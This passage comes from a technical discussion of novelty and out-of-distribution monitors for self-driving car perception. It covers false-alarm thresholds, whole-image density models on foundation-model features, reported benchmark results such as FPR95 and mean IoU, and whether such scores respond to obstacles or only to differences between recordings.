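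The formula assumes independent scores, but objects in one frame share the same light, weather and camera, so their scores tend to be correlated. If each pair of scores has a correlation of 0.5, twenty objects with a 5% false alarm rate each cause a false alarm in 34% of frames instead of 64%. Keeping the frame rate at 5% would then allow a rate of about 0.4% per object, and the threshold would catch 64% of the unknown objects in the example above instead of 58%. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of objects, which gives 0.25% here. It keeps the frame rate at or below 5% under any correlation, but it misses some unknown objects that a higher per-object rate would catch when scores are correlated.

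Counting the flagged boxes suits fog better. If 20 independent objects each have a 5% chance of being flagged, four or more are flagged in only 1.6% of ordinary frames. If fog raises each object's chance to 25%, that happens in 77% of frames. But the count rule can't catch a lone sofa, and correlated scores can cause false alarms, as when one shadow across the street pushes several known objects over the threshold together.

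A simpler method is to compute the final score of many held-out ordinary frames, using whichever rule was chosen, and set the threshold at the value that 5% of them exceed. This accounts for object counts and correlations without modelling them, as long as the frames resemble those the car will meet. The frames should come from many different drives.

An engineer can also run two rules side by side, such as the segment-wise maximum for obstacles and the mean for fog, each with a 2.5% false-alarm rate. The combined false-alarm rate can't exceed 5%, however the two are correlated. The stricter threshold lowers detection only slightly, from 91% to 85% for a disturbance three standard deviations above normal, and the two rules together cover both kinds of shift.

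### One density for the whole image

Keser and colleagues argue for scoring the whole image instead of individual pixels, because making one decision per frame requires far less accuracy than avoiding every false alarm among millions of pixels. They add that a shift in one part of an image makes undetected shifts elsewhere likely, so the car should reprocess the entire frame. This second argument is more convincing for fog, which can affect the whole scene, than for a sofa in the road, which leaves the rest of the street unchanged.

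An early version for driving, by Ranjbar, Yeh and colleagues (2020), in *Scene Novelty Prediction from Unsupervised Discriminative Feature Learning*, uses the Mahalanobis distance. A ResNet-18 turns each image into a vector of 256 numbers. To train it without labels, they treat every training image as its own class. For an image with vector $v$, the probability that it is training image $i$ is

$$P(i|v) = \frac{\exp(v_i^\top v/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(v_j^\top v/\tau)},$$

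where $v_i$ is the stored vector of image $i$ and $\tau$ controls how tightly the vectors cluster. Because the network has to tell individual frames apart, frames that look alike end up with similar vectors. One Gaussian then describes all the training vectors, and the distance to its mean measures novelty.

The training set was 11,000 clear daytime frames from BDD100K. Night frames from the same dataset were farthest from the mean. KITTI frames, filmed in Karlsruhe with a different camera, were closer to the American training frames than BDD100K's cloudy, rainy, foggy and snowy daytime frames were. In this test, weather affected the distance more than the country or the camera did.

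In a 2022 successor, Ranjbar, Hornauer and colleagues, in *Safety Monitoring of Neural Networks Using Unsupervised Feature Learning and Novelty Estimation*, replaced the Gaussian with a von Mises-Fisher distribution, which plays a similar role for vectors of length 1:

$$\phi(v;\mu,\kappa) = C(\kappa)\, e^{\kappa \mu^\top v}.$$

Here $\mu$ is the mean direction, $\kappa$ measures how tightly the vectors concentrate around it, and $C(\kappa)$ makes the total probability 1. Since $\mu$ and $\kappa$ are the same for every image, the density ranks images by the angle between their vector and the mean direction. Unlike the Mahalanobis distance, it therefore does not account for features that may vary more in some directions than in others.

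The AUROC for separating clear daytime frames was 75.7% against rain, 69.0% against dusk and dawn, and 80.4% against night. An autoencoder, which scores each image by its reconstruction error, reached 61.2%, 64.0% and 78.0%. Ranjbar, Hornauer and colleagues attribute the modest figures partly to the labels, since some "rainy" frames look clear and a few labels are wrong.

Both studies also compared novelty with the errors of SegNet, an older segmenter, after training both networks on the same 729 clear daytime images. Less familiar frames generally had higher segmentation loss, with a lot of scatter. Neither study worked out how a car should react to a given level of novelty.

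A monitor can also use features from the detector it protects. In a simulator study, *Enhancing Safety in AI-Based Object Detection for Autonomous Vehicles Through Out-of-Distribution Monitoring* (Chen and Wang, 2025) measured the Euclidean distance between hidden-layer features of YOLOv5, a one-stage detector. Detection accuracy fell as the distance grew. The clearest outliers were unrelated animal pictures, which are much easier to separate from ordinary street scenes than a street scene containing a sofa.

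### The monitor of Keser and colleagues

Keser and colleagues fit a density to whole-image vectors from four frozen foundation models: CLIP, DINO, its successor DINOv2, and Grounding DINO. They compare five ways of scoring a new vector:

1. its average cosine similarity to all the training vectors
2. its cosine similarity to their mean
3. a one-class support vector machine, which draws a boundary around the training data
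4. a Gaussian mixture
5. a normalizing flow with affine coupling layers.

If the training vectors all have length 1, the two similarity scores rank images identically, and a von Mises-Fisher density gives the same ranking.

In most of the tests, the Cityscapes training images define what is familiar, and the validation images serve as the known frames. The table gives FPR95 for the flow, with known frames as the positives, so each value is the share of unfamiliar frames that pass as known. A generator inserted the painted objects into Cityscapes images, the fog is synthetic, and the night and rain frames are real.

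| Source of the features | Lost and Found | Painted objects | Light fog | Heavy fog | Night | Rain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding DINO, Swin-B | 16% | 2% | 36% | 0% | 2% | 35% |
| CLIP, ResNet-50x64 | 37% | 43% | 67% | 21% | 23% | 22% |
| DINO, ViT-B/8 | 59% | 65% | 52% | 9% | 27% | 58% |
| DINOv2, ViT-G | 46% | 69% | 83% | 54% | 31% | 58% |

Grounding DINO with a flow performs best in every column except rain. Keser and colleagues credit its Swin architecture, which combines local and global information. But Swin trained on ImageNet let 44% of Lost and Found frames and 53% of the painted-object frames pass, so the training must account for much of the advantage. Grounding DINO learned to locate objects from text descriptions, and this may preserve details about single objects that training on whole images loses.

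The density model mattered as much as the features. With the Swin-B features, the flow let through 2% of the painted-object frames, the Gaussian mixture 58%, and the similarity to the mean 82%. But with the CLIP features, the flow did worse than the mixture, letting through 37% of the Lost and Found frames compared with 23%.

Keser and colleagues also tested seven scores from a DeepLabv3+ segmenter with a ResNet-50 backbone. On Lost and Found, six of them had AUROCs between 50% and 68%, while the Swin-B monitor reached 95%. The seventh, GradNorm, uses the size of the network's gradients. It reached 80% on Lost and Found and 98% in heavy fog, where a monitor with a CLIP ResNet-50 and a Gaussian mixture reached 85%. The energy score was at chance on all four test sets, even in heavy fog. The warning from Kahl and colleagues applies here because a segmenter's scores start out as a map, and part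 of the weakness may come from how that map was reduced to one number.

At full resolution, the Swin-B backbone processes 16 images per second on a data-centre graphics card, and the smaller Swin-T processes 27. A car at 50 km/h travels about 0.9 metres while Swin-B processes one frame. Keser and colleagues suggest scoring only every few frames or shrinking the images to save more time.

### Does filtering out unfamiliar frames help?

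Keser and colleagues took segmenters trained on Cityscapes and ran them on the Indian Driving Dataset. They ranked the frames by the density the flow assigned them and kept the most familiar 75%, 50% or 25%.

| Frames kept | Mean IoU, ResNet-50 | Mean IoU, ResNet-101 | Mean IoU, MobileNetV3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 43.58% | 45.85% | 34.22% |
| 75% | 44.73% | 46.81% | 35.40% |
| 50% | 46.86% | 48.35% | 36.59% |
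| 25% | 49.38% | 50.52% | 38.36% |

The density contains some information about segmentation errors, since mean IoU rises at every step for all three networks. But raising the ResNet-50's mean IoU by about 6 points requires discarding three quarters of the frames. Mean accuracy, the average share of each class's pixels that the segmenter labels correctly, rises by only 2.4 points.

The same monitor's FPR95 on the Indian dataset was 0%. At a threshold that accepts 95% of Cityscapes frames, practically every Indian frame would raise an alarm, including the familiar quarter in the table. That could be the right response for a car approved only for German cities. The test shows that the density can rank frames within a new country, but an engineer would need a second threshold, set on Indian data, to choose which frames to distrust in India.

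### Is it the obstacle or the recording?

A whole-image score can separate two datasets without responding to the obstacles in one of them. For example, Lost and Found includes car parks unlike the streets of Cityscapes, and the car parks caused false alarms in the pixel scores of Blum and colleagues. The test of Keser and colleagues would count a flagged car park image as correct even if the obstacle in it had no effect on the score.

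When objects were painted into otherwise unchanged scenes, GradNorm had an AUROC of 45%, slightly worse than chance, but it reached 80% on Lost and Found. Keser and colleagues think GradNorm responds more to changes across the whole image than to inserted objects. If so, the Lost and Found frames probably differ from Cityscapes in more than their obstacles.

Results on RoadObstacle21 suggest something similar. A flow on DINOv2 ViT-G features missed 46% of Lost and Found frames but no RoadObstacle21 frames, even though the obstacles in RoadObstacle21 are small. Its images come from more varied roads and conditions, and Keser and colleagues attribute the near-perfect scores to the combination of new objects and new surroundings.

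The painted objects are a better control, and Grounding DINO's 2% with a flow is the best evidence that a whole-image density can respond to single objects. It isn't conclusive, because the flow might be detecting traces left by the image generator. Blum and colleagues suspected a similar problem with pasted objects. The result also depends heavily on the density model, since changing only that to a Gaussian mixture raised the figure to 58%.

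Ranjbar, Hornauer and colleagues also kept the camera and dataset the same by running a test within BDD100K. They trained on 4,571 images without pedestrians and treated pedestrians as the novelty. The AUROC was 72.6%, and it rose to 79.2% when the network also received the preceding frames and the driver's actions. Pedestrians appear mostly on certain kinds of street, so the score may have responded partly to shops and crossings. When they instead trained on all of BDD100K, the frames they listed as least likely included blurred, discoloured and obstructed views, road works, a crane and rare road signs. They did not describe an object lying in the lane in any of the listed frames.

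Image size limits such a score further. The 2020 monitor shrinks each frame to 224 × 224 pixels, so an obstacle covering 0.1% of the image takes up about 50 pixels, or roughly a 7 × 7 square.

A paired test could separate the two explanations. Engineers would film the same stretch of road from the same position, with and without the obstacle, and count how often the frame with the obstacle gets the lower density. If the score depends only on the recording, this will happen about half the time.
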